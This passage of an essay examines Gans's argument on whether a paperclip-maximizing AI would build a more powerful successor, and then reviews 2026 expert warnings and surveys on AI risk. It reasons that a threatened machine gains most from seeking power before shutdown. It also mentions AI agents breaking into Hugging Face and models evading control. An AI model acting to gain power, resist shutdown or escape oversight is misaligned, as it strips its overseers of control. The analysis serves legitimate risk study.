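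Gans then asks how the machine would get power. It has to spend resources to acquire any new ability, and he follows computer scientists who expect an AI to improve itself by rewriting its code, which in effect creates a new AI. To become powerful, the paperclip machine would have to switch on an AI devoted to gaining power. This new AI would be stronger than the paperclip machine and might take its resources, so the machine would face the control problem that people have with the machine itself. Gans argues that a superintelligence would understand this danger and decide not to create the new AI.

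In this ingenious argument, the machine's intelligence is a reason for hope. The argument only partly predicts the "value drift" in *Universal Paperclips*, because players of the game accept the risk of disloyal probes in return for faster growth. A real maximizer might do the same, since it would weigh the risk against the expected gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine expects to make 100 million paperclips without seeking power. It would make a billion if it created a loyal successor and none if the successor was disloyal. Creating the successor gives it more paperclips on average if the chance of loyalty is above 10%. If people are about to switch the machine off, so that it expects to make only a million, any chance above 0.1% is enough. The machine therefore has the least reason to be cautious when people threaten it, which is the situation the paperclip story describes.

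Gans acknowledges that his conclusion assumes an AI can improve only by creating a new AI that it can't be certain of controlling. Otherwise, the paperclip disaster is possible. An AI may also gain some power without improving itself, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

He thinks the greater risk is that a person will deliberately create an AI whose goal is to gain power. Unlike most discussions of the paperclip story, his analysis identifies an assumption that researchers could investigate. They could study whether AI systems hesitate to train successors whose goals might differ from their own.

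### What the warnings of 2026 rely on

When prominent researchers warned about AI in 2026, their arguments, as reported, rarely relied on thought experiments. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarizes several of these warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and mentioned engineered viruses and cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke of models that could evade human control. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of racing towards systems that improve themselves.

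None of these arguments, as the article reports them, includes a paperclip machine, a boxed AI or a basilisk. Hinton comes closest to the AI box when he says that an AI could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people", but his AI does not need a gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment, but in his recent book he bases his argument on how developers make AI systems. According to the article, he and Soares say that developers grow these systems through training and cannot inspect their plans, and that the goals specified in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself. This is close to the lesson he wanted people to draw from the paperclip story. Press reports quote selectively, so the researchers may use the stories elsewhere.

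Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 *Bloomberg* article says that people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It attributes the renewed concern to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies.

Some researchers' worries had moved to current developments before that summer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than employees of AI companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The paperclip story also includes an AI that improves itself, but these researchers were discussing something that companies were trying to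 build.

Researchers still disagree despite AI incidents, and not every warning is representative of their views. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom estimated a high chance of human extinction. The organizers admit that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

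In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But most thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI and from the effects of its spread on society. The paperclip story barely covers either danger, since nobody in it intends harm.

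Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts found similar divisions. Three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at between 60% and 80%. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said too little is known to estimate the risk.

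The stories seem to play a fairly small part in how researchers now argue in public. Instrumental convergence is still important because it is one explanation of why an AI given a narrow task might break out of a test, but researchers can now discuss it using logs of what agents did. The stories may have had more influence earlier, by getting some of these researchers interested in the subject. The surveys cannot show how often that happened because they did not ask researchers how they first came across the arguments.
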